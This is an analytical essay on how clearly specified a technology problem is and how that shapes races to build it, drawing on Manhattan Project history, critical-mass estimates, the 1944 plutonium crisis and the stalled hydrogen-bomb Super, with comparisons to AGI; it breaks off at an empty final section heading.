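# How Knowing the Specifications of a Technology Affects the Race to Build It

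## What does it mean for a technology problem to be well specified?

A technology problem is well specified when the people who set out to solve it already know most of what the task involves: what counts as success, which theory applies, how much of each ingredient they need and roughly what the work will cost. This matters in technological races, where rivals expect a large advantage from finishing first. The atomic bomb of the Second World War is the clearest example of a well-specified problem. People often compare it with the current attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

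Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, call the question of how to build a nuclear bomb "complicated, but clear". Once physicists know that enough atoms of the right type will explode when packed together, the remaining problem is how to pack them. Martin and Halina find no comparable set of clear problems in general AI, and no agreement on how to recognise success. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* draws a similar contrast between the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, and the mapping of the brain, which aims to learn more about nature.

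### Five components

No standard measure of specification exists. A working scheme, put together from several authors' ideas, divides it into five components:

1. A success test, meaning an agreed way to tell that someone has reached the goal. After the Manhattan Project exploded its first device in the Trinity test of July 1945, as Martin and Halina note, everyone on the project knew that they had succeeded.
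2. A governing theory, which explains why a proposed solution should work and rules out others before anyone builds them.
3. Key quantities, the numbers that fix how much of something a solution needs, such as the mass of uranium for a bomb.
4. Separable sub-problems, which different teams can attack at once and whose solutions add up to a solution of the whole.
5. A known production function, the relation between what goes in (money, people, computation) and the progress that comes out.

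Each of these components is a matter of degree, and a problem can have some without the others. For example, doctors can recognise a cured patient long before they know which mechanism to attack. The components also depend on one another. Key quantities usually come from the theory, and without them a sponsor cannot tell whether the job needs a workshop or an industry.

### Structure as a matter of degree

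The scheme's oldest source is AI research. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asked what kinds of problem a computer program could attack. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics. First, it has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying that criterion. Second, a "problem space" can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, the problem space can represent the moves from one state to another. Fourth, it can represent anything the solver may learn along the way. Fifth, if solving the problem means acting on the physical world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only practical amounts of computation and search.

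Simon denied that the list was a formal definition, and thought that none was possible. What counts as "practicable" depends on the solver's power, so how well structured a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it. In chess, for example, the rules fix a best move in principle, but no player can compute it. Players and programs instead use a rough estimate of how good a position is, and the move that maximises the estimate may still lose the game. Simon concluded that problems seldom come well structured. People give them structure by preparing them, and this preparation takes much of the effort of problem solving.

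Simon's best illustration is the design of a British battleship, which he took from an account by Sir Oswyn Murray that was then about fifty years old. The Sea Lords set general requirements for speed, range, guns and armour. Naval constructors drew an approximate hull, and specialists in engines, ordnance, torpedoes and electrical machinery then fitted their parts into it. About fourteen departments worked on the final details, and they settled conflicts between overlapping requirements in round-table conferences. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, yet the process as a whole met none of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. For anyone studying races, the article's most useful point is that specifications develop through the work itself, and a project can look orderly in every department before anyone has shown that the parts will work together.

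### Where research money buys progress

Simon was concerned with whether a solver could start work at all, while the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson asked which social problems would soon yield to research spending in "Three rules for technological fixes" (*Nature*, 2008). According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, their first rule is that a technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution. The second is that people must be able to judge the technology's effects by relatively unambiguous criteria. The third is that research contributes most decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

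Vaccination satisfies all three rules. A vaccine acts on almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. By contrast, teaching reading doesn't satisfy any of the rules well. No method has achieved lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence of improvement, even over a century.

The rule about cause and effect corresponds to a governing theory, and the rule about clear criteria to a success test. The rule about a technical core adds something that Simon's list lacks, a working thing to improve. It also complicates the role of theory, because the first vaccine came from trial and folk wisdom and owed little to basic research. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, had already accounted for such cases. In his account, strong science helps inventors tell promising paths from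 dead ends and test ideas quickly and cheaply, for example in wind tunnels and pilot plants. Where the science is weak, a technology can still advance step by step if practitioners can try variations in use, judge them and copy the good ones. Theory therefore speeds and extends progress but is not required for it.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, use expert opinion to score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. A function F(p₁, p₂, p₃) combines the scores into a single grade, also from 0 to 1, for how promising the technology is. F never falls when a score rises, treats the rules alike, ignores any rule the technology satisfies completely, and equals zero if any score is zero. Multiplying the scores meets these conditions. For example, with multiplication, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a grade of 0.36. Because the scores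 rest on expert opinion, the subject is still far from having a real measure.

The requirement that a single zero makes the whole score zero reflects a sensible intuition about bottlenecks, but it fits poorly with an example that Almudi and colleagues use. Alessandro Volta discovered the electric battery with no body of understanding to guide him and no standard core to improve, so an evaluator who had scored him at zero on those rules would have judged the battery hopeless. Almudi and colleagues accept that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. The same caution applies to the five components. They affect how quickly and predictably effort produces results, but a lucky experiment may still solve an unspecified problem.

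### Surface area and the runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) extended the question to AGI, asking how anyone could tell that it had come within reach of a state-funded effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Their central term is surface area, the extent to which researchers can divide a problem into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before, so hiring more people does little to speed it up. When the surface area is large, separate teams can work in parallel, as they did on isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses in the Manhattan Project.

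Levin and Maas illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. If the American government had spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to allocate the money. The Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, used about 0.4% of national income at its peak.

The runway is their name for the period in which theory is mature enough for massive funding to finish the job within a few years. During this period, a crash programme, a very large and urgent effort that spends money to save time, has a good chance of succeeding. Their models are the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years, and the Apollo moon programme, which took eight. Peak spending of 0.4% of the American economy would have been about $80 billion a year when they wrote. The Human Genome Project, by comparison,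 spent the equivalent of about $400 million a year.

Levin and Maas describe three possible situations for AGI. Researchers may still be approaching the "runway", with basic discoveries to make before the remaining work depends only on funding. Levin and Maas think this is the most likely situation. Researchers may already be on the runway, if the needed breakthroughs have happened and existing kinds of system only need to be scaled up. Or there may be no runway, because a single late discovery that costs almost nothing to apply will turn existing machines into AGI. They think this last possibility would be surprising, because the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the sequencing of the human genome and the Large Hadron Collider all came from large-scale engineering. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a list of famous megaprojects includes only problems that were solved by megaprojects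 and leaves out inventions such as Volta's battery that were not.

Levin and Maas propose six signals that surface area is growing. Two of them, a well-articulated set of sub-problems and an estimated production function, are also components in the scheme above. Three of the others are capital intensity, parallelism and feedback speed. Capital intensity is the extent to which progress depends on things that money can buy in quantity, such as computers, rather than on senior researchers, since doubling their number does not reliably double the number of discoveries. Parallelism means that several approaches to the same bottleneck are available, so one failure does not stop the project. Feedback speed is how quickly researchers can learn whether an approach works, which limits the pace of a project however rich the sponsor is.

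The remaining signal, the behaviour of key actors, is indirect. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money has probably found a use for it, and a government that becomes secretive about AI may know something that outsiders do not. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of multibillion-dollar annual funding for AI laboratories as evidence that nobody had reached the runway, but some laboratories now receive that much. Behaviour is also the easiest signal to misread, because sponsors make mistakes and copy one another's. It still matters, because Levin and Maas expect states to find it harder to cooperate once they believe that a runway has appeared.

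### Specified, easy and known

A well-specified problem can still be extremely hard. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion at the time, and most of it went on technical tasks that a physicist could have stated in a sentence. Theorem proving in formal logic has a nearly perfect test of success, because a program can check the proofs. But Simon observed that the programs of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems because there were so many possible steps. A problem is well specified to the extent that people can see in advance the labour and ingenuity a solution will take, however much that is.

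A problem may also be well specified for the world's experts taken together but poorly specified for a particular competitor, because know-how is spread across many people. In Nelson's example of heart surgery, the surgeon and the anaesthetist each have skills the other lacks, and the anaesthetist may have little idea how to design the apparatus he relies on. Nelson also doubts that any person or small group at Boeing knows how to produce a modern aircraft in all its essential details. Some of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and documents do not fully convey it. Secrecy widens the gap between what experts know collectively and what one competitor knows. Martin and Halina point out that the American authorities classified the answers to the engineering problems of the bomb, while the basic nuclear physics from before and after the war was published. A rival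 could read the theory but would still have had to work out the engineering.

### The bomb and AI in outline

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, usually after a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy and, on average, two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A small lump of material loses too many neutrons through its surface for the reaction to continue. Critical mass is the smallest amount that sustains the reaction, and it depends on the material's shape, density and purity and on what surrounds it. The simplest uranium bomb drives together two pieces that are each below critical mass. Its fissile material, which carries the chain reaction, is uranium-235. This makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, according to Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238,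 which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is laborious because the two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with slightly different masses, are chemically almost identical. A bomb can instead use plutonium-239, which reactors make from uranium-238, but it needs a more complicated method of detonation.

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error in its output and slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce that error, a procedure called gradient descent. Training compute is the total computation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A scaling law is a measured relationship between the model's prediction error and its size, data and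 training compute. AGI has no definition this precise. Levin and Maas take it to mean systems at or above human level in every cognitive domain, while *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that familiarity with the word hides "vastly different opinions" about what it refers to.

Simon's distinction between the part and the whole applies well to AI. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) observes that people choose the data, the model design, the training task and the measures of progress, which leaves the machine a well-structured problem of adjusting parameters. He considers general intelligence itself ill structured, because nobody can list the moves that lead to it or estimate how far away it is, and he infers that reaching it will take inventions nobody has yet made. Simon used the same terms to argue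 nearly the opposite, that ill-structured problems require no new kind of problem-solving process. Classifying the problem doesn't settle which of them is right about AI, but it does show that the uncertainty is about how reducing a model's error relates to the goal people care about.

Without a clear definition of AGI, it is also unclear whether developers can race to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that any race requires a clearly defined goal, and notes that there is no such thing as a GDP race. It accepts that rivals might instead aim for any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. That could serve as a goal, but competitors may not recognise which AI meets it until someone has built one.

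How well a problem is specified could affect the speed of a race, its concentration, and coordination between rivals. Speed covers the time from a serious start to success and the extent to which funding shortens it. Concentration is the number of competitors who stay in. If a problem is clear and its price is known to be enormous, only a few sponsors may be able to pay, or the race may draw in everyone who can read the published theory. Coordination is the ability of rivals to agree on limits. Agreement should be easier when they can state in numbers what they are limiting, but numbers that show the technology is within reach also give each side a reason to hurry.

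## How much did the builders of the atomic bomb know before they began?

In 1942, physicists had the governing theory of the atomic bomb, but they had not yet settled several of the key quantities, and they knew little about plutonium because they had barely seen any. The usual argument for calling the bomb a well-specified problem, that the scientists had finished before the engineers started, is therefore only partly right. Martin and Halina write that the Manhattan Project, which began that year, could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that its staff had to do very little nuclear physics of their own. Ashutosh Jogalekar makes a similar claim in Scientific American, dating the essentials of the theory to the summer of 1942 and describing what followed as mostly engineering.

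### What physicists knew, year by year

James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932 (Martin and Halina give 1930). A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a heavy nucleus that would repel a charged particle. In the winter of 1938 Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch established that neutrons split uranium. Early in 1939 physicists saw that a chain reaction might be possible. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that nobody could have imagined the bomb as a plausible project before fission was discovered. By early 1940 scientists in France, Germany, Britain and the United States had asked their governments to support research into military uses of fission.

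The theory developed quickly, and physicists at first published it openly. In 1939 Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a mathematical account of fission, and Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, derived a formula for critical mass. He didn't put numbers into it until he began working with Otto Frisch, who had also come to Birmingham. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens, but officials let them work on nuclear physics because they thought it less sensitive than radar. In their secret memorandum of March 1940, Frisch and Peierls calculated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was 0.6 kilograms.

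The correct critical mass for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces Frisch and Peierls's error to one assumption, that fast neutrons split uranium-235 about eight times as readily as they do. James Chadwick, by then Britain's leading nuclear physicist, noticed that an American measurement from 1939 implied a far lower value, and he started a programme of experiments in Liverpool to find the true one.

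The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, which reported in 1941 that a uranium bomb was "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". That October James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction. In November a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton called the prospect "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

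J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to work through the theory of the bomb. In April 1943 one of them, Robert Serber, lectured on the results to the scientists arriving at Los Alamos, the new laboratory in New Mexico that would design the weapons.

By the end of 1941, experts in two countries had agreed that a bomb would work if someone supplied the material, but they disagreed about how much it would take.

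### The critical mass of uranium

Mark Chadwick compared the estimates in the original documents with the best modern calculation. All the figures below are for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass (kg) | Estimate ÷ modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee | 9 ("most likely") to 43 ("pessimistic") | 0.2 to 0.9 |
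| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 | 0.04 to 2.2 |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 | 0.1 |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 30 ± 15 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at the first Los Alamos conference | 60 | 1.3 |
| 1943 | Hans Bethe, at Los Alamos | 83 | 1.8 |
| Spring 1945 | Chadwick's later calculation from the data then in use | 66 ± 14 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
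| 1945 | Extrapolation from experiments with enriched uranium | 50.8 ± 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46.4 ± 1.7 | 1 |

The estimates did not improve steadily. MAUD's pessimistic 1941 figure was more accurate than most later ones, and Breit and Oppenheimer then moved away from it. Oppenheimer's April 1943 estimate of 60 kilograms was respectable largely by luck. He overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235 and underestimated how many neutrons each split releases, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Chadwick also finds that the inputs Oppenheimer listed give 77 kilograms in his own formula. A cruder version of the theory gave 200 kilograms from the same inputs, so even the choice of mathematical approximation changed the answer more than threefold.

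Chadwick reconstructs the uncertainty in the April 1943 figure as a range from 27 to 270 kilograms. The range is wide partly because the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a 6% error in the critical radius becomes an error of about 20% in the mass. Errors in the nuclear measurements widen the range further.

Reducing these errors was a large part of the early work at Los Alamos. Staff took apart four accelerators at universities, reassembled them in New Mexico and learned to measure minute samples, because almost no enriched uranium or plutonium existed yet. The uncertainty in how readily neutrons cause fission fell from often more than 25–50% at the start to 5–10% by 1945. Chadwick describes moods at the laboratory swinging between depression and elation as estimates of the required quantities rose and fell. The best calculation of 1945 was still 43% too high. Only direct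 experiments, which became possible once kilograms of enriched uranium arrived, brought the estimate to within 9% of the modern value.

This is a good deal of nuclear physics, and Martin and Halina's "very little" understates it. But they are right about the kind of physics it was. The Los Alamos physicists were measuring constants in a formula whose general form Peierls had worked out in 1939, and they neither discovered nor needed a new law of nature. A governing theory can be complete even when its key quantities are still uncertain by a factor of ten.

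Frisch and Peierls's estimate, the worst in the table, may also have had the greatest effect on history. According to Wellerstein, German scientists predicted the fuel requirement more accurately. In the United States, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, had doubted that a bomb was worth the effort because they understood how hard enrichment would be. They changed their minds partly because the British concluded that a bomb needed much less uranium than people had believed. The MAUD committee had corrected most of Frisch and Peierls's error by then, so the error alone cannot explain the American decision. But it helped start an inquiry that a more accurate first estimate might have discouraged.

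### A factor of ten in the schedule

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, encountered this uncertainty in October 1942, on his first visit to the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, he recalls a meeting where Compton and about fifteen of his senior scientists estimated how much fissile material a bomb would need. Groves asked how accurate the figure was, expecting to hear 25% or 50%. They told him it was correct "within a factor of ten". He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The answer should have surprised him less, because the top of the National Academy's range a year earlier had been fifty times the bottom.

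An example with invented numbers shows why he was horrified. Suppose that planners expect a bomb to need 20 kilograms of material and their plant to produce 2 kilograms a month, so that production would take ten months. If their estimate of the material is wrong by a factor of ten, so is their estimate of the time. A bomb that needs 200 kilograms would take 100 months, or more than eight years, and one that needs 2 kilograms would take one month.

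The time needed to build the plant makes this uncertainty matter a little less. If construction takes 24 months, the planners can expect a bomb after 34 months, but it could take 25 months or 124. To keep to 34 months even in the worst case, they can build a plant ten times as large at roughly ten times the cost, though most of that money is wasted if the first estimate was right. In wartime an undersized plant is the worse mistake, because it may deliver its first bomb after the war has ended, while an oversized one only wastes money.

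Groves went ahead without knowing how much material a bomb would need. In a later interview, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project as *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, he explained that "nobody knew any better". He said the uncertainty lasted until shortly before the first test in July 1945.

Forecasts of time and cost show how well the project's leaders knew its production function. Wellerstein reports that in June 1942 Bush and Conant expected weapons by 1944, and that in December they expected six bombs in the first half of 1945. The project had three by that summer. Their cost forecast was much less accurate. They recommended a programme of $400 million, and the final bill was nearly five times that. The critical mass was only one of many uncertainties behind the overrun. Still, one would expect this pattern from a crash programme whose leaders held to the date and let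 the cost rise.

### Several routes to the same material

Knowing that a bomb needed uranium-235 did not tell anyone how to get it. Scientists had separated isotopes before, for example in extracting heavy hydrogen from water, but never on the scale that a bomb required. By the end of 1942 the project had four candidate methods:

- electromagnetic separation, which bends streams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field;
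- gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through a barrier with extremely fine pores;
- thermal diffusion, which uses the difference between a hot and a cold surface;
- the centrifuge, which spins the gas.

All four methods rely on the small difference in mass between the two uranium isotopes. The physics behind each was sound, but nobody could tell from it which would work best at industrial scale, so the project pursued several at once. Its engineers had essentially abandoned the centrifuge by 1944, although German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected it after the war. The project first treated the other three as competing options but eventually used them in sequence, with each plant passing partly enriched uranium to the next. If planners had chosen only one method in 1942, they might well have chosen badly.

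Plutonium made in reactors offered another route to a bomb. Because it is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically, which is far easier than separating isotopes. Physicists saw its promise from theory alone. Mark Chadwick notes that scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany did so independently around 1939–40, probably before anyone had made any plutonium. Chemists at Berkeley made the first traces in December 1940, so Groves overstated the uncertainty when he recalled that in June 1942 there was still no experimental proof that uranium would convert into plutonium. But nobody had yet run a reactor, which was needed to produce plutonium by the kilogram. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, weeks after Groves had decided to go ahead with the plutonium process at full speed.

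Most of the money went to these routes. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 84% of this went to the two sites that made the material, with 63% going to the uranium complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 21% to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants accounted for just over half of the project's cost. Los Alamos accounted for 4%, and a separate research and development category for nearly 4% more.

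Jogalekar uses Los Alamos's small share of the project as evidence that the bomb was mostly engineering. This fairly describes where the labour and steel went, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge, because measuring a nuclear constant costs little compared with building a factory, while its value determines how large the factory has to be. Research before the project had cost even less. Wellerstein puts American spending on fission between 1939 and 1941 at around $15 million, an amount the army spent in six days in 1944.

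### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos at first planned to use the gun method, which simply joins two pieces of material, for both uranium and plutonium. The physics for uranium was by then becoming well established, and the main difficulty was producing enough of the material. But the designers were largely guessing about plutonium. Chadwick reports that by 1942 chemists had purified only about two millionths of a gram of it, and even in 1943 many of its chemical, metallurgical and nuclear properties were still unknown.

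In 1944 the physicists found that the gun method would not work with plutonium from a reactor, because it contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split without being struck by a neutron and release stray neutrons. The only alternative was implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives. A small group at the laboratory had been studying it as a less urgent option.

In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around the problem. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he gave Robert Bacher a division to experiment with implosion and design a bomb, and George Kistiakowsky another to develop the explosive components. If they had failed, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless for the war, and the whole effort would have depended on uranium. A property of one isotope, which nobody had been able to measure in time, had put about a fifth of the Manhattan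 Project's spending at risk.

In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves reported that scientific problems had ended the hope of having an implosion bomb ready in late spring 1945. He expected the bomb to need more material than planned and to produce less explosive effect per pound. He still expected a first test in early July, and it took place on 16 July.

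This episode is the best evidence that the science was not finished by 1942. It also shows how a good theory helps when a plan fails. The Los Alamos scientists knew exactly why the gun method had failed and what its replacement had to achieve, and they had a working device about a year after the reorganisation. In a field without an agreed theory, a team whose design fails may not know whether to adjust it, replace it or give up the goal.

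The difference between the two materials also explains why the Trinity test used an implosion bomb and the uranium bomb had no test of its own. Implosion was new, and its designers needed to see it work. The gun method was simpler, and by 1945 the scientists had measured how enriched uranium behaved in quantity. Enriched uranium was also scarce. In the same memorandum Groves expected later uranium bombs about every sixty days, and implosion bombs every ten days from late August, so a test would have used up material that took months to replace. Still, Groves wrote afterwards that Trinity could not prove that uranium-235 would behave like plutonium, although he knew of no reason why it should be very different. The first full trial of the uranium bomb was its use against Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

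### A danger that the theory could rule out

The same theory let the builders examine a possible catastrophe before risking it. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Berkeley group, suggested that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, releases energy. If the bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Compton.

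Bethe thought the trip was unnecessary. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and without them a runaway reaction looked extremely unlikely. Teller then studied the question further with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and the three wrote up their results in report LA-602.

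A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Teller and his colleagues calculated both rates and found that the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that reaching the temperatures that concerned them would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration. It also quotes their conclusion that, even with such bombs, another process by which hot air loses energy would add to the margin of safety.

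The method works even when the inputs are poorly known. Groves needed an actual number for the critical mass, and an error in either direction would hurt him. But to rule out ignition, the physicists needed only to show that one quantity stayed above another. They could set every doubtful input to its most dangerous plausible value and check whether the conclusion still held. Teller and his colleagues did this by making generous assumptions about the temperature of the explosion. Such a calculation needs a theory that covers the feared event, and the physics of 1942 included one.

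Discover dates the written report to 1946, after the Trinity test, and according to Nautilus it remained secret until 1973. So the builders' assurance in July 1945 came from Bethe's objections and from earlier calculations within the project. No group outside the project had checked the work. Conant, who watched the test, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire.

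### Germany's decision, and whether there was a race

German physicists had access to the same published theory, and their government also asked whether a bomb was feasible. Army Ordnance reviewed the German uranium work in early 1942 to decide whether it could affect the outcome of the war. Wellerstein reports that the reviewers judged a bomb technically feasible but turned down a full programme because of the expense, the risk and the time it would take. They also expected to win the war soon. Germany kept only a modest reactor project. Wellerstein thinks the decision was based on resources and risk, and that ignorance played little part.

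A separate and much older dispute concerns what Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, believed. Some writers, including the journalist Thomas Powers, have argued that he had moral doubts and held the work back. Critics such as the historian Paul Lawrence Rose reply that he misunderstood the physics and later presented a failure as a choice. Both sides use secret British recordings of captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, in 1945. After hearing about Hiroshima, Heisenberg first gave an estimate of the critical mass that was far too high, and about a week later he gave his colleagues a much better one. The critics infer that he had never worked the problem out properly. His defenders can answer that he solved it quickly once he tried, which suggests that he hadn't tried before.

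The dispute matters less to the history of the race than its fame suggests. The army based its decision on a reasonable estimate of the time and cost. The United States needed about three years from late 1942, with a direct staff that peaked at more than 125,000, and it was not being bombed. A German programme of similar size would have competed for labour and materials with the rest of a war economy under growing strain. Frisch and Peierls had similarly judged a bomb feasible for the United States or Germany but very risky for wartime Britain. A clear specification let each government estimate what a bomb would require, and only the United States chose to commit those resources.

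Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, concludes that no other country was racing the Allies to build the bomb. The refugee scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Hitler would get one first, but by mid-1942 Germany had decided against a full effort, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. He argues that the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, plausibly by as much as a decade. He compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States. Belfield wrote his essay to warn people who might one day call for a sprint to AGI, and his first piece of advice is to make sure that there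 is a race.

The dates support much of his case. The Manhattan Project spent almost all of its money after the German decision, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Wellerstein also thinks the wartime bomb was improbable and depended on British persuasion and on Bush's direct access to President Roosevelt. The figure of a decade is much less certain, because it depends on what governments would have done after a different war.

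Belfield's conclusion is also easier to reach with hindsight, because the German review had not yet taken place when Roosevelt approved the bomb effort in October 1941. Wellerstein thinks the American fear of a German lead was genuine, and the physics gave good grounds for it. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, the theory was in the journals, and the Allied scientists' calculations showed that a large industrial state could build a bomb. But the Allies needed intelligence to find out what the German army had decided.

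## Why did the hydrogen bomb have to wait for a new idea?

The hydrogen bomb is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with the atomic bomb. Los Alamos developed both for the American government, with some of the same physicists, who already knew that fusion releases energy. But for about eight years after it opened in 1943, the laboratory had no workable concept for a fusion weapon. Its only promising concept was called the Super, and when the staff finally checked it carefully, they found that it would probably fail.

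### The Super before 1950

Edward Teller suggested a hydrogen bomb in 1942, according to Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982. *Igniting The Light Elements*, Fitzpatrick's 1998 history of the programme, credits the original idea to Enrico Fermi. During the war Teller and a small group at Los Alamos studied how a fission bomb might ignite fusion fuel, and Teller found a major difficulty. The group's calculations still left enough hope that an April 1946 conference on the proposed bomb, known as the Super, was cautiously optimistic.

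Most of the scientists then went home. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division during the war, reports that the division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946. Even so, judging by its monthly reports, it divided its work about equally between fission and fusion weapons from 1946 to 1949. The calculations needed to test the Super were too large for any computer of the time, and simplified versions left out important factors. The staff prepared a full calculation and waited for a machine that could run it.

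### The advice of 1949 and the order of 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" to the Super. The Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee reported on 30 October.

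The design was too vague for the committee to estimate the cost. It thought that only a full test could show whether a particular model worked, and that it might take many tests to show that no model would. Still, it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. By contrast, Arthur Compton's committee had called the atomic bomb about as certain as an untested prediction could be in 1941.

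All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, for moral as well as technical reasons. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge to renounce it. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee would never have opposed the development if the technical proposal of 1951 had been available in 1949. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's moral objection, which applied even more strongly to a bomb that worked.

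On 31 January 1950, President Truman approved a recommendation from three senior officials that he direct the Commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible. He cut short the one official who had misgivings (Meade, *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, 2018). In public, he said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, put the laboratory on a six-day week, and his staff planned more frequent tests.

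### The calculations that undid the Super

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, checked some of the calculations for the Super by hand on his own initiative. He and his assistant, Everett, found that Teller's group had miscalculated in 1946 and that the weapon would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors make at great expense. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that even with the extra tritium, the reaction would probably not spread through the main fuel. Fitzpatrick reports that a further check on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, convinced almost everyone except Teller and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler. By November Bradbury was telling the Commission that practical success, if possible at all, was distant without "new and presently unforeseen conceptions".

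In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) concluded that the work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to Soviet intelligence, had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and could pass on only what had been worked out there by then. Bethe therefore inferred that anyone who followed Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb would have reached the same dead end.

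While Ulam calculated, most of the laboratory was preparing a fusion experiment for the spring of 1951, part of a test series called Greenhouse. Bethe divides the Super into two problems. The experiment addressed the one that nobody seriously doubted could be solved, but by late 1950 the other appeared to have no solution. The staff expected the test to succeed but thought it irrelevant. This was a more serious version of the weakness in Simon's battleship example, where each department's work could look orderly before anyone knew whether the parts would fit together.

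The uncertainty also made it hard to plan the factories. Truman approved two new reactors in June 1950 and three more by October, but the estimate of the tritium required kept rising. General Groves had faced a similar problem with fissile material in 1942, but he could plan for the top of his scientists' range, because an adequate supply would give him a bomb. For the Super, nobody knew whether any practical amount of tritium would be enough.

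### From the order to the idea, and from the idea to the test

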